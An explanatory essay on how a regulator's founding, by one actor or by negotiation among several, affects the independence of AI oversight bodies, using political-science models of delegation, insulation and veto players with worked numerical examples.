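# How a regulator's founding affects the independence of AI oversight bodies

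## What is an independent regulator, and who counts as its founder?

An independent regulator is an organisation that sets or enforces rules for an industry without taking instructions from the politicians in office or the firms it supervises. Every country in Western Europe has some, in fields such as telecoms, energy and financial markets. Since 2023, governments and companies have begun to build comparable bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), which test the most capable models, write safety standards or check what developers do. Some of these bodies have a single founder, such as a president, minister or company, while others are negotiated among political parties, branches of government or competing firms. Political scientists have long studied how an agency's founding affects its later independence, mostly in older regulators, and the people now designing AI bodies face the same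 choices.

Two American examples show why it matters who founds an oversight body. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Department of Commerce in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities in 2025, both without an act of Congress. The second body is still planned. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are competing frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. They intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI,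 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf.

It is hard to say whether CAISI or the companies' planned body is more independent. A new administration can redirect CAISI, and one has, but AI companies do not choose its head. Under the current plan for the companies' body, no president could dismiss its head, and one company would presumably need the others' agreement to change its rules. But all its founders would be companies whose models it is supposed to judge.

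### Independent from whom?

Political scientists usually define independent agencies as governmental bodies that have some specialised public authority of their own and are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) takes this definition from Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet. Neither CAISI nor the companies' body fits it. CAISI is governmental, but it sits in a department under a cabinet secretary. The companies' body would have no elected official above it, but it would also have no public authority. For AI, it is therefore more useful to assess separately how independent a body is from its founder, from elected politicians and from the companies it supervises.

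Two of those parties are often the same people. When a minister creates an institute, independence from the founder is the same as independence from politicians, at least until an election gives the founder's powers to a successor who may not share the founder's aims. When companies create a body, the founder is the industry under supervision, and even if government has no role, the body may be unable to rule against the firms that set it up.

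A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it supervises instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic argument for expecting capture, which is that an industry has both the motive and the resources to shape the rules that bind it. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, therefore use separate indicators for a regulator's distance from politicians and its distance from firms. For each, they look at whether the regulator forms its own view and whether it can turn that view into decisions without outside constraint. Both are matters of degree, since no agency works in isolation from the people around it.

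They also suggest that a regulator's independence from politicians and its independence from firms offset each other. They argue that a regulator cannot serve both, so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal from firms. This seems right only where politicians and firms want different things. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may ask a regulator for the same things the companies want, and the regulator could then depend on both.

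Independence from politicians is also a poor substitute for independence from industry, and vice versa. Maggetti compared how newspapers judged the British and Swiss competition commissions in 2006 and 2007. They found the British commission credible and the Swiss one less so, even though it was free from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti take this as a sign that a regulator also has to look independent of industry. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers two cases and relies on press coverage.

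### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection a body gets from its written rules on appointment, dismissal, funding and powers. One important example is removal protection, a rule that the head can lose the post only for stated causes and not for disagreeing with someone. Removal protection is a common form of insulation, which is any design feature that makes later political or commercial interference harder.

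Independence in practice is the extent to which a body decides against the wishes of its founders, politicians or the firms it supervises when it sees reason to. It is harder to observe, because a regulator that never contradicts a minister may be obedient or may simply agree, so researchers look for indirect signs. For independence from politicians, Gilardi and Maggetti's indicators include the partisanship of nominations, political influence over the budget, and how often people move between the agency and politics. For independence from firms, they include how often people move between the agency and the firms, the outside work of board members, and whether the agency has enough money to do its job.

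A regulator's formal independence can differ from its independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compare the two in sixteen European regulators, looking at independence from elected politicians. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more independence in practice than their rules gave them. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong rules but much less independence in practice. Across the sixteen, formal independence accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in independence in practice, and Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that good rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice.

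The exceptions support that conclusion better than the overall figure does. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with no link and with a strong one. The sample also leaves out bodies with hardly any formal protection, a group that would include an AI institute inside a ministry. We therefore can't infer from these sixteen fairly well-protected agencies that protection makes no difference.

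A regulator can be independent and still do its job badly. The British Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff, and Gilardi and Maggetti class it as independent both formally and in practice. But critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

### Who counts as a founder

A founder is a person, government, party or company whose refusal would have stopped the body from being created or from getting its first rules. A single-founder body is one that one actor could create and design without anyone else's agreement. A negotiated founding requires the agreement of several founders, each of whom could have refused. Being consulted does not make anyone a founder, so a ministry can invite comments from forty companies and still be the only founder.

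A failed White House plan shows where this test is awkward. According to Stan, the three companies at first wanted a body with federal oversight, and officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* says the draft stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the companies to find an industry consensus before the government became involved, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* also reports.

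A president doesn't legally need any company's approval to issue an executive order, so the order would have had one founder in law, although the president clearly had more people to satisfy politically. A test that counts only the legal power to refuse will miss these informal vetoes. But anyone can apply the test by reading the documents, whereas claims about who really blocked a draft order usually rest on anonymous sources.

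There are several ways to create AI oversight, and the quickest is by executive decision. A president signs an order, or a minister sets up a unit in a department, as happened with the US institute. A successor can use the same power to change what they set up.

A legislature can also found a regulator by statute. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) summarises a plan of this kind, which the Australian prime minister and three other ministers announced on 10 November 2026. A new regulator would enforce binding safety duties on frontier AI companies, and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not yet published a draft law. If one disciplined party controls the government and every chamber of the legislature, it can write such a law without negotiating, and the regulator then has a single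 founder even though a statute created it. The founding becomes a negotiation when the government needs votes from outside its own ranks or the signature of a president from another party.

A single company can found its own overseer. Six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its own board review its compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government asked for these arrangements, but each company appoints its own committee and hires its own auditor. Such an auditor differs from an independent verification organisation, which is a private body licensed or recognised in law to check a developer's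 safety practices.

Rival companies can instead found a body together, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do. Theirs would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds and which sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, for example, but the AI companies' body would currently have no government supervisor. The founders need not include the whole industry. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of evaluations but could come under the body's standards later. They would then be subject to rules they had no power to refuse at the start.

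The last route is an agreement among industry, government and civil society. It is rare, but private security has a working example in the International Code of Conduct Association, which governments, security firms and civil society groups founded together in 2013. The nearest AI case is the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies have endorsed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The pledge creates no organisation, and nobody has yet explained who would enforce it.

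### An index of formal independence

To compare the rules that different foundings produce, researchers need a common scale. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built one by adapting earlier measures for central banks. He wanted to test whether governments give up control to make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser can no longer easily break it. His later work added political uncertainty, a founder's doubt about whether it or a rival will hold power in future.

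The index runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence) and covers 21 items in five dimensions. Six items concern the agency's head and the same six concern the members of its management board. Four deal with its relationship to government and parliament, four with its finances and organisation, and a single item with its regulatory powers. Each item has a fixed list of possible answers with a score between 0 and 1. The average of the items gives the score of a dimension, and the average of the five dimensions gives the index:

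Index = (head + board + relationship + finances + powers) / 5

Averaging in two steps gives the items unequal weights. A single item about the regulator's head makes up a thirtieth of the index, while the one item on powers makes up a fifth. A body that can only give advice scores zero on powers, so its total cannot exceed 0.80, however well its rules protect its staff.

Real agencies score well below 1. The 33 regulators in the first study scored between 0.00 and 0.75. Gilardi later extended the scoring to 106 regulators in seventeen countries, where the average was 0.41 and the highest score was 0.83. About a fifth of the 106 scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself.

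Two hypothetical agency heads illustrate the scoring. A minister appoints the first and can dismiss them at will. Parliament and the government jointly appoint the second to a single protected term of six to eight years.

| Item | Minister's appointee | Score | Protected head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | At the minister's discretion | 0.20 | Six to eight years | 0.80 |
| Who appoints | One minister | 0.00 | Parliament and government jointly | 0.75 |
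| Dismissal | At the minister's discretion | 0.00 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | No rule against them | 0.00 | Not allowed | 1.00 |
| Renewal | More than once | 0.00 | Not possible | 1.00 |
| Independence a formal requirement for the post | No | 0.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Sum | | 0.20 | | 5.22 |

The minister's appointee scores 0.20 / 6, or about 0.03, and the protected head scores 5.22 / 6, or 0.87. Since the head's status is one of five dimensions, this difference changes the overall index by about 0.17 (0.84 / 5). If the rules for board members differ in the same way, the overall difference doubles to about 0.33. That is most of the difference between the average score in the 2005 study (0.41) and the score of a ministry that regulates directly (0).

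Gilardi weights the variables equally and acknowledges that combining them is "unavoidably arbitrary". He reran his analysis with different weights and got similar results. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later derived weights statistically from the data, and Gilardi and Maggetti note that the resulting index correlates quite strongly with Gilardi's. The choice of weights is therefore probably not the main worry.

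One item in the measure of formal independence gives a score of 0.75 for joint appointment by parliament and government, and zero for appointment by a minister. Founders who negotiate often want a say in who runs the body, so they tend to write joint appointment into its rules. The agency's higher score is then partly a result of how it was founded, so some of any link between negotiated founding and formal independence is built into the measure.

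If a minister alone appointed the protected head and every other protection stayed the same, the sum would fall from 5.22 to 4.47 and the average from 0.87 to 0.745. The whole index would fall by 0.025, or by 0.05 if the same change also applied to the board. Scores in the 2005 study had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the built-in advantage is modest. The item has some justification, since two appointers who must agree are less likely to choose a loyal follower of either. But a study of negotiated founding has to test that claim, so it is cleaner to drop the item and check whether the link remains.

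Other items can lower a negotiated body's score. An agency that is fully accountable to parliament scores zero on the accountability item, and one that shares its regulatory powers with parliament gets only half marks for powers. A legislature that bargains for joint appointment may well bargain for supervision too, which would offset some of the points the agency gained from joint appointment.

Another limit of the index is that it measures independence only from elected politicians. An agency funded entirely by fees from the industry it regulates therefore earns the full 1.00 for the source of its budget. That score makes sense if the concern is a finance minister cutting the budget, but it would be seriously misleading for an AI standards body funded by frontier developers. Gilardi asks critics to judge the index against the definition he chose, not every possible meaning of independence.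 That is fair, but it means the index can't be used to determine how independent a body is from the firms it supervises.

### Four checks for AI bodies

AI oversight bodies range from units in ministries to groups of companies. Many have too short a record to judge their independence in practice, but four checks on their rules can be applied to all of them.

The first is who appoints and dismisses the head. This part of the index carries over most easily, provided that it allows for companies holding these powers alongside ministers and parliaments. Dismissal matters as much as appointment. If three rivals choose a head together but any one of them can remove her, she has to keep all three satisfied. She has considerable independence if removal requires a unanimous vote.

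The second is who funds the body, and whether they can stop. A body that depends on a yearly government budget is exposed to pressure from politicians, and one funded by companies is exposed to pressure from them. Company funding carries much less of this risk when a law sets the fee and requires firms to pay it than when members can withhold their dues. The amount of funding also matters, because a body without the staff to do its own analysis has to rely on what the developers provide.

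The third check is who can change or abolish the body. The index has an item on who can overturn an agency's decisions but none on who can rewrite its founding rules. It helps to count the veto players, the actors who must agree before a law or rule can change. A minister can close a unit that a minister opened, but repealing a statute takes a legislature and sometimes several parties. In a voluntary company body, the founders may need each other's consent to amend the rules, but members can also leave, and little of the body remains if enough of them do.

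The fourth is whether an evaluator needs the consent of the supervised companies to access their models and publish its findings. An evaluator needs access to a model, often before its release, and must be able to report what it finds. If the developer can refuse access, set the terms of the test or hold back the results, the evaluator depends on the developer even when ministers have no control over its head or its budget. The Australian plan would legally require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with penalties for those that refuse. It would also require them to notify the government of incidents, but Piper Alderman points out that the announcement does not address how far officials may use the information in those reports.

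## Why would a single founder give up control?

A founder that needs nobody's consent can write the rules on appointment, funding, amendment and access to suit itself, so it will presumably keep control. A minister who can set up an institute alone has little obvious reason to protect its head from dismissal or guarantee its budget, since both make it harder to get the decisions the minister wants. Independence here means independence from the founder and from whoever later holds the founder's office.

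The economics of delegation supports this prediction. An agent given a task may pursue other aims, so the usual advice is to keep some means of control. Gilardi therefore calls delegation to an independent regulator a paradox. He rightly doubts that the need for expertise is the main motive, since a government could hire experts and still give them instructions. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) count expertise among the benefits of independence, because independence encourages staff to invest in learning their field. But they also list costs, including less accountability to politicians and the public and a possible opening for capture.

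### Control through procedure

Founders can steer an agency without giving it orders. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that politicians choose an agency's procedures so that its decisions will suit the coalition that created it, even when nobody in the coalition is watching. They had made the core of this argument in a 1987 article, and the 1989 paper added an explanation of why politicians can't simply correct an agency afterwards.

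Suppose the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president agree on a pollution law, and the agency then applies it more strictly than they intended. If the president likes the stricter version, the president will veto any new law that reverses it, and the stricter version will stand unless Congress can override the veto. Even if all three dislike the agency's version, they have to bargain again from a different starting point and will probably not reach the original deal. Founders therefore do better to constrain the agency before it acts.

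A founder can influence an agency's decisions by controlling what it knows and what it has to prove. When McCubbins and colleagues wrote, an American drug company had to prove that a product was safe before selling it, while a chemical could stay on the market unless someone proved that it was dangerous. When the science is uncertain, the chemical rule favours chemical companies over environmentalists, without anyone telling the regulator to do so. A small budget similarly favours well-organised groups, because the agency depends on them for information.

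A founder can also give interested groups the right to take part in the agency's decisions. Under the most formal version of American rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, ask for comments, let interested parties cross-examine witnesses at a hearing, and publish the evidence for its conclusion. Groups that the founder wanted to help can then alert politicians, which McCubbins and colleagues call sounding a fire alarm, so politicians don't have to monitor the agency themselves. The delay also gives politicians time to step in before the new policy takes effect. A founder who fears that the agency will do too little can instead write into the statute a deadline for issuing a rule.

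McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck in favour of the groups the founders wanted to help. They expect the agency to run on a kind of autopilot afterwards, changing its decisions when those groups change their minds, without a new law.

This kind of control is easy to miss when judging independence on paper. A minister could fully protect the head of an AI institute from removal, but require the institute to prove that a model is dangerous and give developers sixty days to object before it publishes a warning. The head would score well on Gilardi's dismissal item, but a minister who wanted few warnings would still get that result through these requirements.

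A lone founder needs these tools less than a coalition does. A president can dismiss the head of an executive agency or issue an order without asking the House or the Senate, so McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to care more about structure and procedure than the president does. The tools become more useful to a lone founder who expects a rival to take over, because the rival will inherit the power to dismiss, while procedures written into a statute stay until someone repeals them.

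It is less clear that procedures work as founders intend. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests this on a reform of how Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This is evidence against the theory that founders can use procedures to favour the groups they want to help, although Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. People who stand to lose money have a strong reason to comment, so a right to comment may help a founder's opponents as much as its supporters.

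### Promises that others will believe

A founder may give up control because nobody will believe its promises while it keeps control. Gilardi retells the classic example, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave in 1977. A government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. But people build anyway if they expect the government to give in. Once the houses are standing, the government would rather protect them than let them flood, so it builds the defences and ends up with both, although it wanted neither. If people had believed the announcement, nobody would have built, and the government would have had no reason to change its mind.

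The political scientist Giandomenico Majone used this reasoning to explain independent regulators. A government that wants private companies to build telephone networks or power stations will promise them favourable rules. Once the companies have built them, they can't move them elsewhere, and the government may be tempted to change the rules at their expense. Companies that foresee this won't invest. The promise is easier to believe if a regulator outside the minister's control applies the rules, because the minister can no longer break the promise alone.

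Investors had a further reason to doubt a government that owned one of the competitors. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) reports that in 1999 eight of the fifteen EU member states still held most of the shares in their main telephone company. A 1997 EU directive required governments with a significant stake to separate regulation from ownership, so some governments had less choice about giving up control than the theory assumes.

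The argument works best when the founder needs something that others can refuse to provide, as investors can refuse to invest. Gilardi therefore expects credibility to matter less in health and safety regulation, which aims to protect consumers rather than attract investment. Much AI oversight is closer to this kind of regulation, but a company that founds its own overseer may still badly need credibility if customers could go to a competitor or a government could impose stricter rules.

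A government that mainly wants to reassure firms has little reason to make the regulator independent of them as well, and may even welcome close ties between the two.

### Expecting to lose power

Politicians may also give up control because they expect to lose it anyway. Gilardi recounts that the political scientist Terry Moe compared authority over policy to a property right that passes to the next government without compensation. A party in office can build the agency it wants, but its opponents will take over that agency if they win, so the party may prefer an agency that neither side controls.

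De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the means Moe had in mind, including statutes that spell out the agency's task in detail, professional staff who will defend their autonomy, limits on political oversight and a larger role for the courts. With any of these, the founder loses some control over its own agency and may get one that works badly. Moe wrote that such structures "appear strange and incongruous" by normal standards of effective organisation.

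Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, had made a similar argument about courts. Legislators strike bargains with interest groups, which offer votes or money in return for a favourable law. The law is worth more to a group if it lasts. If judges answered to the politicians in office, a new majority could get them to reinterpret old laws without repealing them, and groups would offer less for new ones. Independent judges who apply a law as the legislators who passed it intended make the bargain last, so legislators have a selfish reason to leave them alone.

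This works only if the judges stick to the original bargain. After Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, courts required the Environmental Protection Agency to stop air quality from deteriorating significantly. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the law's founders had not anticipated this requirement, and that they could not substantially undo it because they disagreed about what to do instead. So independent judges can protect a bargain from the next government and still change it themselves.

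A simplified version of de Figueiredo's model, with invented numbers, shows when a party would choose insulation. Without insulation, a party gets 1 in each period it controls policy and 0 when its rival does. An insulated agency gives the party 0.6 in every period, whoever is in office. That is less than 1 because the party can no longer direct the agency and the protective rules make the agency less effective.

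The party is in office now and has a probability p of holding office in each later period. It values each period at 0.9 times the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), so a payoff of 1 in every later period is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 today. This gives:

Value of keeping control = 1 + 9p

Value of insulation = 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6

Control is worth 1 + 9p to the party and insulation is worth 6, so the party does better to insulate when p is below 5/9, or about 0.56, and to keep control when p is higher. For example, control is worth 4.6 when p is 0.4 and 8.2 when p is 0.8.

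The threshold depends on how much the party gives up by insulating the agency. If the insulated agency gave the party only 0.4 per period, the party would insulate only if p were below about 0.33. Impatience also lowers the threshold. With the original 0.6 but a discount factor of 0.5, p would have to be below 0.2, because the party gives up control now and benefits only after it loses office.

In De Figueiredo's own, richer model, two groups compete for office indefinitely. Each decides whether to scrap the other's programmes, and each can choose insulation the first time it wins power. He uses the model to correct Moe, who argued that politicians insulate programmes because they are uncertain who will hold office. Uncertainty is greatest when p is 0.5, but a party gains most from insulation when it has little chance of returning to office. When insulation has moderate drawbacks, only the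 weaker group chooses it. De Figueiredo concludes in the published paper, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), that the conditions for insulation are rare.

De Figueiredo illustrates the argument with American tariffs. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of 30 congresses and Democrats in only 5. Republicans usually raised tariffs and Democrats cut them, each undoing the other's work. When the Democrats were back in power in 1934, they passed a law that moved authority over tariffs from Congress to the president, as the model predicts for a party used to losing.

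De Figueiredo's other example is early radio regulation. Broadcasters and listeners both wanted a regulator to stop stations from interfering with each other, and no organised opponent seemed likely to take over. In 1927 Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion and few procedural constraints. He infers that its founders saw no need to insulate it. But wide discretion can also make an agency more independent, and the commission had several members, which Carrigan and Poole count among the usual formal protections, so the radio case supports the model less clearly than the tariff case does.

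A lone founder can create an independent body, but mostly does so when it expects to lose power or needs others to believe its promises. A government that expects to stay in office and has no sceptical investors to convince will probably keep control. Companies don't face elections, so the need to be believed usually matters more for a company founder.

### Insulation that a successor can repeal

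The calculation assumes that insulation lasts. If the next government could end it with a signature, the party in the example would get 0.6 instead of 1 while it held office, and would still get 0 once its rival took over and abolished the protection. The party would be better off keeping control, whatever the value of p.

Insulation has some value even if a rival might repeal it. Suppose the party with a p of 0.4 faces a rival that gets one attempt at repeal. If the attempt succeeds, the party loses 0.4 in the first period and in each later period until it first loses office, or about 0.63 in total. If the attempt fails, the party gains 1.4, the difference between 6 and 4.6. It should therefore choose insulation if it thinks the chance of surviving repeal is better than about 31 per cent.

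Lone founders have trouble protecting an agency from their successors because the freedom that lets them act alone usually lets their successors act alone too, as happened with the US AI Safety Institute. De Figueiredo explains that Moe and Caldwell made a similar point about parliamentary systems. If a government can easily pass a law protecting an agency, its successor can repeal that law just as easily, whereas American laws are harder to undo because the American system has more veto players.

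Rivals may still leave each other's agencies alone. In de Figueiredo's model without insulation, each side can spare the other's programme today so that the other will spare its own later. This cooperation is easiest to sustain when the two are evenly matched. With a discount factor of 0.9 and even chances of office, each side must get more than 0.55 per period from coexistence to cooperate. A party that expects to win 80 per cent of the time needs more than 0.82, because it has less to fear from retaliation. An agency with hardly any legal protection could therefore survive several changes of government and then lose its independence once one party became dominant.

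According to Steven Vogel's account of British telecoms reform in the 1980s, which Gilardi quotes, officials in Margaret Thatcher's government favoured independent regulators partly so that Labour could not easily capture them. A Labour majority could have changed the law, but repealing a statute takes parliamentary time and attracts attention, which may be enough to deter a government with other priorities.

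### Shifting the blame

Founders may give up control even if they don't care whether their policy lasts. De Figueiredo cites Douglas Arnold's argument that legislators hand decisions to autonomous agencies to avoid blame for the results. Gilardi takes a similar idea from Christopher Hood and suggests that it may explain why some health and safety regulators are well protected. Sweden's pharmaceuticals regulator scores 0.69 on his index of formal independence, while Spain's electricity regulator scores 0.44. If reassuring investors were the only motive, the electricity regulator should score higher. But the comparison is weak evidence for blame-shifting, because Swedish regulators generally score relatively high.

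Blame-shifting would change the result of the worked example. Suppose being able to blame the agency is worth 0.3 to the party in each period it holds office. For a party with a p of 0.8, insulation is then worth 6 + 0.3 × 8.2 = 8.46, slightly more than the 8.2 it gets from control. Even a party that expects to stay in power would create an independent agency, so one can't infer from an agency's independence that its founder feared defeat.

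A founder who wants to avoid blame needs the public to see it as somewhat separate from the agency, but it can still keep some influence. A minister might publicly announce the agency's independence while keeping control of its budget or calling its head in private. Too much interference would defeat the purpose, because the public will blame the minister if it learns who really made the decision. That risk gives the agency some independence in practice, mostly on decisions the minister would prefer not to make.

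Some governments may have given up control without much calculation. Gilardi finds that European governments influenced one another, and argues that they adopted independent regulators partly because this had become the normal and respectable choice, whatever the regulators achieved. A founder who copies others to look respectable has no particular reason to make the agency hard to abolish.

The rules on repeal may therefore reveal more about a founder's motives than removal protection does. If a founder fears its successor, it will try to put the agency's protections where the successor can't easily change them. A decree can be enough for a founder who mainly wants someone else to take the blame.

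## Why might several founders produce a more independent body, and when would they not?

A founder that needs others' consent cannot write the rules to suit only itself. Suppose two parties must both agree before a regulator can exist. Each would most like to run it and would least like its rival to. Since either can refuse, neither gets its first choice, and a regulator that neither controls may be the best arrangement both will accept. This can happen even if neither party values independence or expects to lose the next election, as long as they distrust each other now.

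Mutual distrust among the founders can also protect the regulator once it exists. If they need each other's consent to change its rules or overturn its decisions, a decision that angers one founder will stand as long as another prefers it to the alternatives. This makes the regulator more independent of its founders, who are often also the politicians in office. Whether it also makes the regulator more independent of the firms it supervises depends on who the founders are.

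Parties that distrust each other may agree to create a neutral regulator. They may instead create none, write rules so detailed that the regulator has little left to decide, or split the seats on its board among themselves.

### Agencies with several masters

In Hammond and Knott's model (*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, 1996), a US federal agency's freedom depends on how far the president and Congress disagree. The pollution law that McCubbins and colleagues described is an example, since a president who liked the agency's stricter version could veto any bill reversing it.

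Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy across a whole political system becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or when their aims are further apart. He expects this stability to give officials and judges more independence. A review from the Independent Institute applies his reasoning to the European Union, where rules that make policy hard to change shift power to appointed officials and the courts.

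Suppose an AI regulator has to decide how strictly to test new models, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 100 (the strictest testing possible). Each founder has a preferred level and likes a decision less the further it is from that level. The founders can replace the regulator's decision only if they all agree.

If a single founder prefers a policy of 50, the founder will leave the regulator's decision alone only if it is exactly 50. If the regulator chooses 60, the founder will move it back to 50.

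If three founders prefer testing levels of 30, 50 and 70, any decision from 30 to 70 will stand. If the regulator chooses 60, for example, the founders at 30 and 50 will want less testing and the founder at 70 will want more, so each side will refuse the other's change. But all three would agree to replace a decision of 80 with 70, or a decision of 20 with 30.

Now suppose the founders are three companies that want testing at 10, 15 and 20, while the public wants 60. Only decisions from 10 to 20 survive. If the regulator chooses 60, all three companies will agree to cut it.

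| Founders who must all agree to a change | Preferred levels | Decisions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One minister | 50 | 50 |
| Two parties | 30, 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Three parties | 30, 50, 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Three companies | 10, 15, 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Three companies and a government | 10, 15, 20, 60 | 10 to 60 |

If every founder must agree to overturn a regulator's decision, the decisions that survive are those between the lowest and highest levels the founders prefer. Founders with preferences in between don't change this range, so ten companies with preferences between 10 and 20 give the regulator no more freedom than two companies at 10 and 20. Wikisum, an archive of students' notes on political science, summarises Tsebelis's more general result that adding a veto player may not change the range of policies safe from being overturned, while moving the players' preferences further apart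 widens it.

The spread of the founders' interests therefore matters more than their number. Adding a government that wants 60 makes the companies' regulator far more independent than adding another company that wants 12, because with the government included, the founders won't all agree to stop the regulator from testing as strictly as the public wants.

The companies' regulator has some independence from each company. It can set testing at 20, and the company that wants 10 cannot reverse this alone. But it can't be stricter than its strictest founder wants, so it isn't independent of the industry.

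All this depends on the rule that the founders must be unanimous to change a decision. If any two of the three founders at 30, 50 and 70 can change it, only a decision at 50 will stand. If the regulator chooses something lower, the founders at 50 and 70 will vote to move it to 50, and if it chooses something higher, the founders at 30 and 50 will do the same. The regulator then has no more freedom than it would have under a single founder at 50.

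### What the range leaves out

When founders disagree, the regulator can choose any decision within the range they can't overturn. Suppose three founders want testing set at 30, 50 and 70, where a higher number is stricter. If the regulator's head hopes for a job in the industry, she may choose 30, and the founders who want stricter testing can't correct her. Freedom from politicians can make capture easier, because it also protects decisions that favour the firms.

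A regulator may also choose not to use its freedom. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) questions the common assumption that agencies always try to expand their power. The US Environmental Protection Agency argued, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, before reversing its position. Gersen suggests that such agencies may care more about their autonomy than about how much power they have. If so, they may avoid the controversial decisions that would test their independence.

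Disagreement among founders also protects only arrangements that continue by default, such as a statute that stays in force until the founders agree to repeal it. A yearly budget runs out unless they agree to renew it, so one hostile founder can cut off the regulator's funding by refusing, and each additional founder adds to that risk.

An agency that answers to several bodies may also come to depend on the one whose wishes are clearest. *The Diversity of Delegation and Consequences for Bureaucratic Responsiveness* (2013) uses federal executives' perceptions of their agencies. It finds that agencies with several missions put the president's policy demands ahead of those of Congress, which struggles to give them cohesive direction. PoliSciData's *Congress Oversight vs White House Influence on Agencies* summarises another survey of federal executives, in which oversight by more committees weakened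 Congress's collective influence. Executives may misjudge whom they obey, but both results suggest that dividing control among founders can give more influence to a rival that acts alone.

### How an agency made a coalition possible

The discussion above starts after the founders have reached a deal. *From classical to progressive liberalism* (Foster and Warren, 2024) examines a case in which two groups could agree only because they expected an agency to carry out the policy.

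In the late nineteenth century, two groups of Americans disliked the growing power of railways and other large companies. The populists were farmers and industrial workers, and the liberals were mostly educated urban professionals. Together they might have been able to regulate business. But the liberals feared that a joint victory would strengthen the populists, who could then push for much more radical laws and had no convincing way to promise that they wouldn't.

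Foster and Warren model this as two rounds of lawmaking. In each round, a member of Congress sets policy and gives more weight to the group with more influence. The groups are more likely to get the member's attention if they work together. Stricter regulation in the first round gives the populists more influence in the second.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the liberals would refuse to form a coalition. On the same 0–100 scale of strictness, existing regulation is at 30, the liberals want 50 and the populists want 80. A coalition would move regulation to 50 in the first round. That would make the populists the stronger group, and they would move it to 80 in the second, which is further from what the liberals want than the existing 30.

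If the groups don't form a coalition, Congress has an even chance of acting anyway, with the same results. If Congress doesn't act, regulation stays at 30 in the first round. The populists are then still weak, so both groups support a move to 50 in the second round.

The table adds up how far policy is from each group's preferred level over the two rounds, so lower numbers are better.

| | Liberals | Populists |
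|---|---|---|
| Coalition without an agency | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| No coalition (average of the two outcomes) | 25 | 55 |
| Coalition with an agency at 55 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

Without an agency, the liberals stay out of the coalition, because joining would mean 30, which is worse for them than the 25 from staying out. An agency changes their minds because they expect educated professionals like themselves to run it and to have enough political influence to keep regulation at 55 in both rounds. The populists would rather have a coalition without an agency, but the liberals won't join one. A coalition with an agency means 50 for the populists, which is still slightly better for them than the 55 they could expect without a coalition.

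In this model, the agency survives because its staff can put enough pressure on Congress to leave the agency's policy alone, not because of removal protection or a fixed budget. If the staff had little influence, the liberals would have no reason to think the agency could hold back the populists later.

Foster and Warren find a similar pattern in the history. The head of the National Grange, a farmers' organisation, said the people wanted "no board of railroad commissioners", only clear laws. The liberal reformer Charles Francis Adams Jr. had already called in 1871 for expert tribunals with discretion to apply general laws. In the 1890s, company mergers, the army's suppression of the Pullman railway strike and the disfranchisement of many southern workers shifted policy further in favour of business, so the liberals had more to gain from a coalition. State regulatory boards multiplied between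 1905 and 1907. In Congress, farmers' representatives accepted agencies because they needed votes from less agricultural states.

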